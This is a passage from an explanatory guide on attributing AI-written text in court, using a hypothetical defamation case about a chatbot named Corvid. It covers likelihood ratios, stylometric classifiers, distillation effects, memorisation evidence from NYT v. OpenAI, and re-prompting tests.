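|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 6 | about 400 | about 4% |
| 0.001 nats | 0.3 | about 1.35 | about 35% |

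For the 400 tokens of the Lind paragraph, the ratios would be about 3,000 and 1.5.

No test can reliably distinguish two models from a short text if their output distributions are too similar. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) shows that, for models that draw each token independently from a fixed distribution, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test add up to at least ½e^(−ND). Here N is the number of tokens and D is the divergence between the models in nats per token. For 300 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, the two rates add up to at least 37%.

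In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergences between real models from the probabilities the models gave to 10,000 fixed texts. Copies of a small model trained from different random seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte between a model and its fine-tuned version, and 2.2 between randomly paired models of any type. At four bytes to a token, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 nats per token, or 14 times the larger of the two illustrative figures. If that carried over to chatbot replies, 300 tokens would be far more than enough to tell such models apart.

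This result may not carry over to chatbot replies, because the texts were extracts from a training corpus, and two chatbots answering the same question may agree much more closely. Model size could matter too. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. The larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. The largest had only 410 million parameters, so this is a weak guide to current systems. The models also agreed more on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives, so much of the evidence in the Lind paragraph would come from a minority of its words.

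Radvand and colleagues tested the calculation on four open models. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of news and Wikipedia passages, had it write a 300-token text for each, and attributed every text to the model that assigned it the highest probability. The false positive rate never exceeded 2%. The miss rate was at most 4% except for Llama 3, where it reached 14% on news and 10% on Wikipedia. The test also included Llama 2, which is from the same family as Llama 3.

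These results are better evidence than the paper's theoretical guarantee, which improves exponentially with text length, but very slowly. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the guarantee's upper limit on the false-positive rate is still above 100% at 50 million tokens.

### What Lind would need

Unlike Lind, the investigators in that experiment knew the prompt, could read every model's probabilities, and had the true source on their list.

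Probabilities are the easiest to replace. If a provider doesn't report them, an investigator can estimate them by repeatedly sampling the model's next token. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples at each position usually worked almost as well as the exact probabilities. For Lind's paragraph, that would take 400,000 requests to a version of Corvid that may no longer exist. The interface would also have to let the investigator supply the start of the reply.

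A source missing from the list is harder to handle, as it was for the five-label classifier. Radvand and colleagues offer a second test that needs only the suspected model. It checks whether that model predicts the text about as well as it would predict its own writing. The proof assumes that any other source differs from the suspected model by some minimum amount, and a model distilled from Corvid might not differ that much. In their main experiments with this test, the other source was always a human writer, so the results do not show that the test can distinguish a model from its imitators.

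The worst problem is that the prompt is unknown. Suppose Reeve typed "Repeat the following passage exactly" and pasted in the paragraph about Lind. Almost any chatbot without a safeguard against such requests would comply. If Corvid copied each token with probability 0.9999 and a rival with probability 0.999, the chance of a perfect copy would be 96% for Corvid and 67% for the rival. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.4, even if the two models' own prose were very different.

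An investigator who doesn't know the prompt has to average over the possible prompts, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a short question would make the paragraph 400 times as probable from Corvid as from the rival. Suppose also that, whichever chatbot Reeve used, these exact words were 100 times as likely to come about through dictation as through the rival answering the short question. The ratio then falls from 400 to (400 + 100)/(1 + 100), or about 5. How much an investigator can learn from the text therefore depends on how likely it is that someone dictated the words or asked for an imitation, and the rest of the case may provide good evidence about that. Cebrian and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that if one model can be made to imitate another, an investigator can learn nothing about the source from the output.

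Some tests can work without the prompt if the developer helps. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the tendency of models to memorize later training data better than earlier data. The developer repeats the last stretch of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the disputed text is more probable under the original model than under these copies. With tiny story-writing models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a text unconnected with the original training run would produce a result this strong less than once in 1,000 times.

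On OLMo 2, a more realistic open model with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of trials. Another version takes less compute. It needs no retraining and counts the eight-token sequences that the text shares with each batch of training data. This version was far too weak for short texts, since its median p-value was still 0.30 with 640,000 tokens.

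Halden could run the retraining test on Corvid, but Lind could not. A positive result might also mean that the text came from a model fine-tuned from Corvid, since the method can detect those too. If Reeve had dictated the paragraph, the test should find nothing, because Corvid's training would not have shaped the wording.

### How many models there are to rule out

Cebrian and colleagues add a practical argument, that the number of plausible source models doubles about every six months. They started from a Stanford catalogue that listed 359 models and 112 datasets in January 2025. They then counted every closed model once, and every open model once in its original form and once more for each dataset that someone could use to fine-tune it:

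N = closed models + open models × (1 + datasets).

This gives more than 30,000 candidates by 2025 and a doubling time of 0.50 years. If each fine-tune can combine up to three datasets, the total rises to nearly 10 million and the doubling time falls to 0.28 years.

Only about 1% of these 30,000 models were in the catalogue, and the rest are hypothetical combinations that perhaps nobody has trained. The count could also be too low, since people can fine-tune on unlisted private data. The count measures how many models someone could make, which is a poor guide to how many could have written a particular text.

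The number of candidates affects the prior odds, as in the search through 100,000 guns. If there were 30,000 equally likely rivals, a likelihood ratio of 3,000 would leave odds of only 1 to 10 on Corvid. But the rivals are not equally likely, because Reeve named a public chatbot and few people have access to an obscure fine-tune on somebody's own computer. At 0.02 nats per token, about 35 extra tokens would offset a doubling of the candidates, though Lind can't make the paragraph longer.

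Computing power is not an obstacle for a single text either. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that the Frontier supercomputer could score a 100,000-token document against every model in the catalogue in about 1.3 seconds. Their 200-year figure is for checking everything Americans generate with AI in a year. The estimate assumes access to all the models' weights, and the main obstacle for closed models is the lack of that access.

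### Many samples instead of one

Investigators sometimes have thousands of outputs from one source, which lets them compare whole distributions. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents a tool for this called Anubis. It takes a set of disputed samples, draws an equal number of new ones from the suspected model, and looks up the probability the model assigns to each. It then sorts both sets by probability into buckets, each covering a twofold range.

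A global test compares how the two sets spread across the buckets. A local test compares how often identical samples recur in the two sets within each bucket. Anubis attributes the disputed set to the model only if the set passes both tests. Unlike the likelihood ratio between two models, this method needs no access to the rival model's probabilities.

Canonne and colleagues tested the tool on 164 short Python problems, with 2,000 answers to each from three small coding models. They mixed the answers in varying proportions and asked whether most of a set, or very little of it, came from the suspected model. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen set with a high proportion of the suspected model's answers above one with a low proportion. Guessing scores 0.5. Scores were consistently above 0.9 when the two proportions were at least 70 percentage points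 apart, for example 90% against 20%. They also report at least 80% reliability with 1,000 samples.

Lind has only one sample, a single paragraph that falls into one bucket, so there is no spread to compare. Many texts by other models could fall into the same bucket. The local test relies on repeats, which are common among short programs that solve the same problem but almost never occur among 300-word passages of prose. Anubis also had the exact prompt for every answer. Lind could enlarge the comparison set by asking Corvid for 2,000 new paragraphs, but the disputed set would still contain one text.

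## Identifying a model by its writing style

A style expert without access to Corvid's token probabilities can still collect plenty of its writing. With enough samples, software such as the classifier in Lind's case can learn a stylometric fingerprint, meaning the regularities of wording, punctuation and structure that distinguish one model's writing from another's. Such classifiers are close to perfect when the disputed text resembles their training material, but considerably less accurate when it doesn't. Few have been trained on texts like a 300-word accusation against a charity treasurer.

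### Training a classifier

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* follows the usual procedure. The researchers gave 799 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families, which produced about 6,400 texts of known origin. They then turned each text into numbers, using four groups of features:

- Layout: length, sentence and paragraph counts, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases.
- Grammar and vocabulary: the variety of words, the share of function words such as "the" and "of", and common sequences of parts of speech.
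- Word and character sequences: counts of single words, word pairs and strings of three to five characters, weighted so that sequences found in nearly every text matter less.
- Embeddings: another model's numerical summary of what the text means.

The classifier itself can be simple. Logistic regression gives family k the score

sₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, wₖᵢ is how strongly that feature points to family k, and bₖ is a constant. The formula that turns logits into token probabilities also turns these scores into probabilities for the families. Training adjusts the weights until the right family usually comes out on top. To score a disputed text, the expert calculates the same features and reads off the result.

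The researchers trained the classifier on all eight models' answers to four fifths of the prompts and tested it on their answers to the rest, so no test prompt appeared in training. It named the right model family for 81% of texts, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It scored 80% using only word and character sequences and 52% using only layout.

Lind has only a screenshot, so the features that survive copying matter most. The researchers cut words from both ends of each text and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Layout features then scored only 26%, but word and character sequences still scored 68%. Much of what identifies a model is therefore its choice of words, which a screenshot preserves.

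### Modelling each family's writing

A classifier trained to separate model families may rely on incidental differences in its training texts that disappear in the next release. ATLAS, the system in *Who's Behind the Text?*, instead learns to predict each family's writing. It keeps the original weights of an open 7-billion-parameter model fixed and adds a small set of adjustments for each family, trained to make that family's texts as probable as possible. ATLAS then runs the disputed text through every adjusted model and compares the probabilities they give to each token.

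The obvious next step would be to add up the logarithms of the probability ratios, as in the likelihood calculation for two known models. But the adjusted models only approximate the real ones, so one badly predicted token, perhaps an unusual surname, could outweigh the rest of the text. ATLAS limits this by giving family k a score for token t that can never exceed 1:

rₖ,ₜ = Πⱼ≠ₖ min[ pₖ(yₜ) / pⱼ(yₜ), 1 ]^(1/T).

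Here pₖ(yₜ) is the probability of token yₜ under family k's adjusted model, and the product runs over the rival families. A family scores 1 on a token if no rival predicts it better. T softens the penalty when a rival does. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then picks the family with the highest average.

Suppose there are two candidates and 100 tokens. Corvid's model gives 99 of the tokens a probability 5% higher than the rival's model does, but the rival's model gives the last one a probability 1,000 times higher. Adding logarithms favours the rival, because its advantage on the last token (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9) is larger than Corvid's combined advantage on the other 99 (99 × ln 1.05 ≈ 4.8). With T = 1, the limited scores favour Corvid, 0.990 to 0.953.

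In a smaller training run, this change raised accuracy on unseen versions from 78% to 83%. But the result is no longer a likelihood, so an expert would have to calibrate it before giving a court a likelihood ratio.

The researchers tested ATLAS on MAABench, a benchmark they built from texts of 90 to 220 words by GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. All five families answered the same prompts. The training set had about 30,000 texts per family, which came from the oldest of four versions. These texts were news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. The new text types were patent abstracts and forum questions, which the models wrote under a different system prompt.

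The last column converts ATLAS's accuracy into a likelihood ratio for its verdict, on the assumption that errors fall evenly on the other families.

| Test material | ATLAS | Best of nine other methods | Likelihood ratio for ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions and text types | 99.7% | 99.6% | about 1,400 |
| New text types | 98.0% | 95.3% | about 190 |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% | 21 |
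| New versions and new text types | 74.3% | 65.3% | 12 |

Lind's case belongs near the bottom of this table unless the expert can train on Corvid as it was in March 2026. An expert who quotes 99.7% to a court would be describing a different test from the one applied to Lind's paragraph. *kNNProxy* (2026) also uses one likelihood model per source and got 84% right, but on four much older models that were all in its training data, so the same accuracy can come from quite different tests.

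### New versions

Unlike the hypothetical classifier in Lind's case, ATLAS does not spread its errors evenly. On new model versions, it assigned 32.5% of Gemini texts and 13.7% of GPT texts to Claude. In the hardest test, where the text type also changed, those shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. ATLAS correctly identified over 92% of Claude's own texts, but in that test a verdict of "Claude" was less than twice as probable for a Claude text as for a Gemini text. If Gemini is the realistic alternative, the likelihood ratio is therefore below 2, whatever the classifier's average accuracy.

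ATLAS was also less accurate on releases further from the version in its training data. Retraining would help, and it takes few samples. With only 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS still scored 80% on new versions. The harder part may be getting samples of the right version after the provider has withdrawn it.

Telling versions apart is even harder. The same-family tests in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, described earlier, included six pairs of Llama models, and the classifier scored 61% to 72% on them. If its errors are split evenly between the two models in each pair, those scores correspond to likelihood ratios of only 1.6 to 2.6. The hardest pair was the small and large models of the Llama 3.1 release, and the easiest was the large Llama 3.1 model against a Llama 4 model. A style expert should be very reluctant to say which release of Corvid wrote a 300-word text.

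### Naming a source without a candidate list

A frontier model can also identify which model wrote a text without any special training. This approach now works better than critics assumed when they mocked the literary magazine Granta in May 2026 for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. Desai and colleagues gave each detector one text, with no web access and no list of candidates. They asked it to name the source model's developer, family and version, list its evidence with quotations, and state its confidence.

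Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight labs. For those eight, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was right 20% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12%. When these detectors got the exact version wrong, they tended to name an older model from the same lab. Fable almost never identified a 2026 version, but it named the correct version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, probably because its training data contained more of those models' writing.

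Fable correctly attributed 99.8% of the texts from those three labs. But when it answered "Anthropic", it was correct only 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", only 39%, because it also gave those answers for texts from other labs.

Anthropic's models wrote 299 of the 2,542 texts, and Fable labelled 99.3% of those 299 "Anthropic". Only 51% of its "Anthropic" labels were correct, so it must also have given that label to about 13% of the other texts. The likelihood ratio for an "Anthropic" label is therefore about 0.993/0.127, or 8.

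Even that figure is an average over this particular collection of models. Fable made only two mistakes on the 973 texts from the three largest labs, so when it names Claude, that is very strong evidence for Claude over GPT or Gemini. But it also attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, so the likelihood ratio for Claude over Kimi K3 is about 1.1 at most. A court told only that Fable is "99.8% accurate" would not learn how much the strength of the evidence depends on which models are being compared.

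Fable's explanations can still be useful, because an investigator can check them. Desai and colleagues pooled the explanations into a profile of each large lab's style. GPT hedges, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably and ends quietly. Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, and its news articles contain invented sources.

Some of the best clues are typographical. Fable correctly traced one story to Gemini 3 Flash partly because the story mixed curly and straight apostrophes and had stray trailing spaces. According to Fable's explanation, the stylistic habits alone could fit several models. A screenshot would preserve the apostrophes but lose the trailing spaces, and a retyped copy might lose both.

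### Style that passes from one model to another

Distillation looks like the main cause of false attribution to the large labs. When a distilled model inherits the style of a large lab's model, an expert who correctly recognises that style still attributes the text to the wrong source.

The clearest evidence comes from models whose teachers are publicly known. In a test on six distilled models, including the GPT-distilled Qwen model mentioned earlier, a version of ATLAS covering GPT, Claude and Gemini assigned most of each model's texts to the true teacher. Another of the six started from the same Qwen weights but was trained on Gemini's outputs, and ATLAS attributed 63% of its texts to Gemini. The style of both Qwen models followed the training data rather than the original weights.

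Kimi's releases suggest that a commercial model's apparent source can change quickly. Fable attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, but none of K3's. Fable, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed nearly all of K3's and GLM-5.3's texts to Claude. They also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to GPT. Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

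A detector may also misattribute a text because it defaults to a famous name when it meets an unfamiliar model. Desai and colleagues found that this explains most of the open-model texts attributed to Claude, since the detectors' explanations cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. The explanations for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts did cite those traits, including Claude's dry wit.

That evidence is a little circular, since a detector that has attributed a text to Claude may be biased toward reporting Claude's traits in it. But Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, and reported far fewer of those traits in them. A separate stylometric analysis showed the same shifts in style. Inheritance therefore seems the better explanation for these two models.

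None of this proves that a particular company copied another's model. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026, so a developer's model could pick up a rival's style without the developer intending it. For Lind, the cause makes no difference. If another chatbot writes like Corvid, a match with Corvid's style is poor evidence against Halden.

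An expert who suspects that a particular distilled model wrote a text can test for it directly. With samples from both teacher and student, the classifier in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* told them apart 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time in three pairs. But the student has to be among the candidate models, so someone must know it exists and have access to its outputs.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

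A classifier can also be set to give no answer when its confidence is low. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI-written books averaging 59,000 words, leaving one model at a time out of training and checking whether each method declined to attribute that model's books. Every test used the same confidence threshold, because an investigator wouldn't know in advance whether the true source was among the models the classifier was trained on.

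No method was best in every case, and models missing from the training data generally hurt performance more than unfamiliar genres did. In Italian, Chinese and English, a neural classifier became less reliable on books by the missing model when it was trained on more books. Greco and colleagues suggest that it became overconfident and attributed those books to models it had been trained on. This happened with whole books, so the short length of Lind's paragraph is not the only problem.

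The three-family version of ATLAS could also reject a text if none of its family models predicted the words better than the original, unadjusted model. For two models with no reported distillation from GPT, Claude or Gemini, it rejected 68% and 75% of texts and falsely attributed the rest. For seven recent commercial models from other companies, it rejected at most 0.4%.

One of the seven was Kimi K2.6, and 85% of its texts best matched the Claude family. Fable, which could give any answer, had usually recognised the same model as Moonshot's. The two tests used different texts, but the lack of a correct option probably explains much of the difference in results. Lind's expert should therefore add as many plausible models as possible to the list before relying on a rejection threshold.

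### Short, edited and imitated texts

Length alone is not a serious obstacle for Lind, since the ATLAS tests used texts of 90 to 220 words. There is less evidence that a source can be named at that length without a list of candidates. The median news article in Desai and colleagues' collection had 874 words and the median story about 2,000, and Fable's two errors on texts from the three largest labs were on pieces of just over 500 words. A screenshot showing only the first few lines of a reply would be much harder to attribute.

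Editing reduces accuracy more. The table gives the results for the eight model families in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, with likelihood ratios again calculated on the assumption that errors are evenly spread. For "stripped" text, the researchers trimmed the ends and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. The 50-word extracts were also paraphrased and stripped.

| Text | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
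|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 81% | 31 |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 78% | 25 |
| Fully paraphrased | 72% | 18 |
| Fully paraphrased and stripped | 56% | 9 |
| 50-word extracts of the last kind | 22–27% | 2.0–2.6 |

A model's stylistic fingerprint survives paraphrasing better than one might expect. Even so, someone can turn fairly strong evidence into weak evidence in seconds by running the text through a second chatbot.

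Mixed authorship makes attribution even harder, because the model has less freedom in what it writes. Trained on other collections of prompts, the classifier identified the source of 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewrites and 39% of texts that combined supplied sources. On a benchmark of seven open models, ATLAS correctly attributed 99.8% of ordinary news articles but only 42% of texts in which a model had revised and continued human writing. The best of the other methods scored 32% on those texts.

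Reeve may have written a draft about Lind and asked Corvid to tidy it up. If so, a style test would probably fail to identify Corvid, even though Corvid produced every word in the screenshot. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that Corvid was not involved.

A classifier trained in one language also transfers poorly to another. Trained on English texts, the eight-family classifier scored 39% on replies the models wrote in Chinese and 35% on replies in Persian. When it was trained on Persian and tested on English, it scored only 20%. Greco and colleagues found that methods based on word sequences were almost useless across languages, even with entire books.

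These tests used texts that models composed in each language. If somebody had translated the Lind paragraph from Swedish, the translator, human or machine, would have chosen the English words, so the Swedish original would be better to examine.

Deliberate imitation is harder to measure because the result depends on the imitator's effort. In one relevant experiment with human targets, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, then to name the author of each comment. Among the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could recognise from their real comments, it attributed at least one of the imitations to the target in 45% of cases. A model that can recognise a style can apparently also imitate it, at least well enough to cause errors in its own attributions.

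Reeve could fool the classifier without a skilled forger. The invented classifier labels 4% of other models' texts "Corvid". Suppose Reeve had access to it and asked another chatbot for 50 versions of the accusation. If each version had an independent 4% chance of being labeled "Corvid", the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. Versions from one chatbot would resemble each other, so the real figure could be quite different. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary texts doesn't apply to a text that somebody chose because it got the label they wanted. An expert should ask who had access to the detector before the text appeared, and should prefer a detector that the person presenting the text could not have used.

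### Error rates and reproducibility in court

Under the *Daubert* factors, style analysis is strong on testability but weak on having a single known error rate, because its accuracy ranges from almost zero to 99.8% depending on the conditions and the level of claim. The expert has to show which conditions match the case, and often nobody will have tested them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* warns against using its method as "a standalone basis for decisions about individuals".

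Lind's expert could run a new test for this case. Generating text costs little, so the expert can have Corvid and its rivals, including any known imitators, write thousands of accusations, then put these through the same cropping and retyping as the screenshot.

The size of the test also limits how strong a claim it can support. If the classifier labels none of n independent texts from other sources "Corvid", the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the expert would need about 3,000 such texts without a mistake. The texts would also have to cover many different prompts, since 3,000 near-copies would be much weaker evidence.

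The result from a classifier like ATLAS is easy to reproduce because ATLAS builds on a public model and has published code. An expert can save the exact weights and give them to the other side, who can rescore the paragraph and test their own texts.

A commercial chatbot is much harder to rely on as evidence in court. Its provider can change or withdraw it before trial, and the new version may have a different error rate. When asked to identify which person wrote a Reddit comment, Fable was nearly twice as accurate as Opus 5.5, which had been released less than two months earlier. Over five runs on the same comments, Fable's overall accuracy stayed within about a percentage point, but it gave the same name every time for only a third of the comments. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another.

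The expert should therefore record the exact model identifier, the full prompt, the settings and every answer, including those that count against the attribution. The expert should also run the test outside any personal account. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a command-line version of Claude quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written. If Lind pasted the paragraph into a chatbot with memory switched on, the answer might draw on earlier conversations about the dispute.

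A persuasive explanation does not make up for these problems. When frontier models judged the separate question of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, based on its prose, pairs of them agreed 96% to 97% of the time. They agreed much less on which evidence had decided the verdict, with an overlap of 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert can treat a detector's stated reasons as leads to check, but a court shouldn't assume that they caused the verdict.

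The detector may also come from a party to the dispute. If Halden's lawyers asked Corvid who wrote the paragraph and it answered "Claude", Lind could fairly object that Halden controls Corvid's training and system prompt. In Desai and colleagues' tests, four of the five detectors were no more accurate on their own lab's texts than on other labs'. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for almost everything. The overall result is mildly reassuring about bias, but those companies had no lawsuit that depended on the answers. If the court hears such evidence at all, the other side should have access to the same version of the detector and the chance to test it on texts of its own.

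Independent researchers can also have an interest in the results. Employees of Pangram and Google DeepMind helped write that study, which evaluates systems their companies make. They disclose these ties, which are no reason to dismiss the results, but a court should know about them.

A fairer procedure would be to hide the Lind paragraph among several hundred similar ones of known origin and give the whole set, unlabelled, to detectors from companies with no stake in the case. The known texts would show how often each detector is wrong on this kind of material. Agreement between detectors would still not be independent confirmation, because they make the same mistakes. If three detectors each gave a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of Claude, multiplying the ratios to get 512 would overstate the evidence, because all three would probably have labelled the text "Claude" even if Kimi K3 had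 written it.

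## Re-prompting the model

Lind's expert could also re-prompt Corvid with the question that Reeve claims to have typed. If Corvid doesn't reproduce the paragraph, that is almost no evidence that Corvid didn't write it. If it does reproduce the paragraph word for word, the most likely reason is that it retrieved the published screenshot or was trained on it.

### Exact and near matches

The screenshot cuts off the question, so the expert has to start from Reeve's memory of it and add other questions that could have led to the same reply. They ask Corvid each question many times, starting a new conversation each time, and ask rival models equally often. The expert then looks for exact matches, near matches such as long shared phrases, and the same claims in different words.

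Exact matches are hardly worth looking for. Suppose Corvid gave each of the paragraph's first 100 tokens a probability of 0.7 when it chose them. The probability of producing those 100 tokens again is

0.7¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶,

or about 3 in 10 million billion. Even a million runs would give only about 3 chances in 10 billion of a repeat. So the expert should expect no match whether Reeve is honest or lying, and the likelihood ratio for "no match" is practically 1.

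Short matches are common and are weak evidence that Corvid wrote the text. If Corvid has started a sentence the same way, it will reproduce a 20-token phrase about one time in eight when each token has probability 0.9. Phrases that predictable for Corvid are often predictable for other models too.

Near matches need a baseline, because replies to the same question resemble each other whichever model writes them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* includes an experiment that shows how much the baseline helps. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding, averaged the embeddings of all eight models' replies to the same prompt, and subtracted the average:

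zₘ = eₘ − (1/8) Σⱼ eⱼ.

Here eₘ is the embedding of model m's reply, and zₘ is what distinguishes that reply from the others. With plain embeddings, the classifier identified the correct model family for 66% of texts. After the subtraction, it was correct for 84%, slightly more than with all the standard features combined. The subtraction also helped distinguish a small Gemma model from its larger teacher model, with 88% accuracy compared with 78% for the combined features.

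This is a good reason to run the rivals as well as Corvid. But the researchers knew the prompt for every reply. If Lind's expert guesses the prompt wrong, the subtraction removes the wrong average.

### Counting accusations

Corvid may never repeat the paragraph, but if it tends to accuse Lind of theft, other runs should produce the accusation in different words. The expert can estimate how often. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no accusation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate when no run contains the accusation. The same bound applied to a classifier with no errors.

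| Runs without an accusation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one accusation in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column matters because Reeve could have asked 50 times and posted the worst reply. After 300 runs without the accusation, it would be surprising if Reeve got it on the first try, but not after many tries. People also tend to post replies that surprise them, so rare outputs are more common in screenshots than in ordinary use.

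The bound holds only for the conditions the expert tested. If the expert asked "Who is Anna Lind?" and Reeve asked "How much did Anna Lind steal?", even 3,000 clean runs would reveal very little about Reeve's conversation.

Suppose instead that Corvid accuses Lind of theft in 60 of 200 runs, while three rivals never do in a combined 600 runs. Corvid's rate is about 30% and the rivals' average is probably below 0.5%, so the accusation is at least 60 times as likely to come up in a run of Corvid as in a run of a rival picked at random.

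That ratio does not bear on whether Reeve faked the screenshot. Someone who fakes a screenshot to hurt Lind is almost certain to include an accusation, whereas Corvid makes one only 30% of the time. The accusation therefore slightly favors a fake over Corvid, by a factor of about three.

An arbitrary mistake is much better evidence. If the paragraph gives the stolen sum as $48,200, a figure found in no source, and Corvid keeps producing it, a forger working without Corvid would have been very unlikely to choose the same number. A forger who had asked Corvid first could still have copied it.

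### When a match means little

A match is weak evidence when another source could easily have produced it. If the charity's website gives the year Lind became treasurer, any chatbot with access to the site's text can repeat it. If the expert's prompt mentions theft and prison, a reply that mentions them may only be repeating the prompt.

Memorised text is harder to assess, and it is central to *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright infringement suit filed in December 2023. Exhibit J to the complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4 allegedly produced several paragraphs of Times articles. In a brief seeking to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person had to supply portions of the articles the test was meant to elicit.

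The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) calls OpenAI's hacking claim false and irrelevant. It says the Times prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of articles, and argues that this was necessary only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

Both documents are advocacy, but they agree that the prompts contained the openings of the articles. Supplying an opening does not explain how GPT-4 could continue for several paragraphs in nearly the newspaper's words, so the examples are good evidence that it had memorised text. They would be poor evidence of which model produced a particular copy, because any model that had memorised the same article might continue it in the same way. OpenAI's brief compares the behaviour to an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" and automatically supplies the next words,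 but that response would not show which American was speaking.

### What a later test cannot restore

Even with Reeve's exact question, the expert would be missing much of what Corvid received on 12 March. Halden may have changed the system prompt or retired the version that ran that day. Earlier messages in the conversation could have raised the subject of theft, and so could Corvid's memory of Reeve's other chats if, for example, Reeve had spent a week asking about charity fraud. If Corvid searched the web, it may have found a page about another Anna Lind who did go to prison, and that page may since have disappeared.

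Providers have made this argument themselves. In its brief, OpenAI objects that the Times did not reveal its settings or whether it had used a system prompt, which could have told the model to act like a Times reporter and reproduce articles verbatim. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, the defendants sought details of the authors' ChatGPT tests. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), a magistrate judge agreed that nobody could replicate the tests without the exact prompts and account settings. A higher judge later overruled the magistrate judge's order for other reasons.

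The argument also works against providers. If Halden said it had asked Corvid about Lind 500 times without getting an accusation, Lind could reply that Halden had not recreated Reeve's conversation either.

Reeve can supply some of the missing information by opening the original conversation, exporting the account's data and showing any saved memories. Running the question again from Reeve's account is of limited use, because the account may now contain weeks of chats about the dispute, and these could affect the answer.

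### After the text is published

Once the screenshot is public, Corvid can find it through a web search, and Halden can train a later version of Corvid on it. Even if the chance that either has happened is only one in a million, that is about 3 billion times the chance of Corvid independently generating the same 100 tokens again. An exact match obtained after publication therefore suggests that Corvid had access to the text, but it is almost no evidence of whether Corvid wrote it.

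Shared content becomes unreliable too. News reports about the lawsuit will put Lind's name next to words like "theft" and "prison", even if every report makes clear that the accusation is false. A model trained on those reports may generate an accusation that earlier versions never produced. Testing rival models is a partial check. If they all begin to produce the same accusation after March, news coverage is a better explanation than anything peculiar to Corvid.

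The best protection is to test a version whose weights Halden fixed before 12 March, with search and memory switched off. If only later versions are available, small errors can show which copy of a text a model was exposed to. OpenAI's brief uses a similar clue, the dateline "NEW YORK" in a passage that ChatGPT returned while browsing the web. The dateline was missing from the Times's own page but present in copies on other sites. If someone misspelled a word while retyping the Lind paragraph, and Corvid reproduces the misspelling, Corvid was probably exposed to the retyped copy.

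Publicity can also make a real behaviour disappear. After Lind complains, Halden might add a filter that blocks any reply about Lind. OpenAI attributed the Exhibit J results to a bug that it had committed to addressing, so failing to reproduce them later would not show that the original results were false.

### Disclosing every run

An investigator who re-prompts a model often enough will eventually get a close match by chance. If an ordinary rival model closely matches the Lind paragraph once in 1,000 runs on average, 5,000 runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one match. A reader who sees only that match cannot tell whether it took one try or thousands.

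OpenAI alleges that the Times needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to produce Exhibit J. If that is right, the exhibit contains at most one example for every 200 attempts. This would matter a great deal to a claim about what ordinary users see, but much less to the claim that GPT-4 had memorised the articles, because nobody gets several paragraphs of nearly verbatim text by luck, even in 20,000 attempts. Lind's case is more like the first claim, since the expert wants to know how likely Corvid was to accuse Lind in an ordinary conversation.

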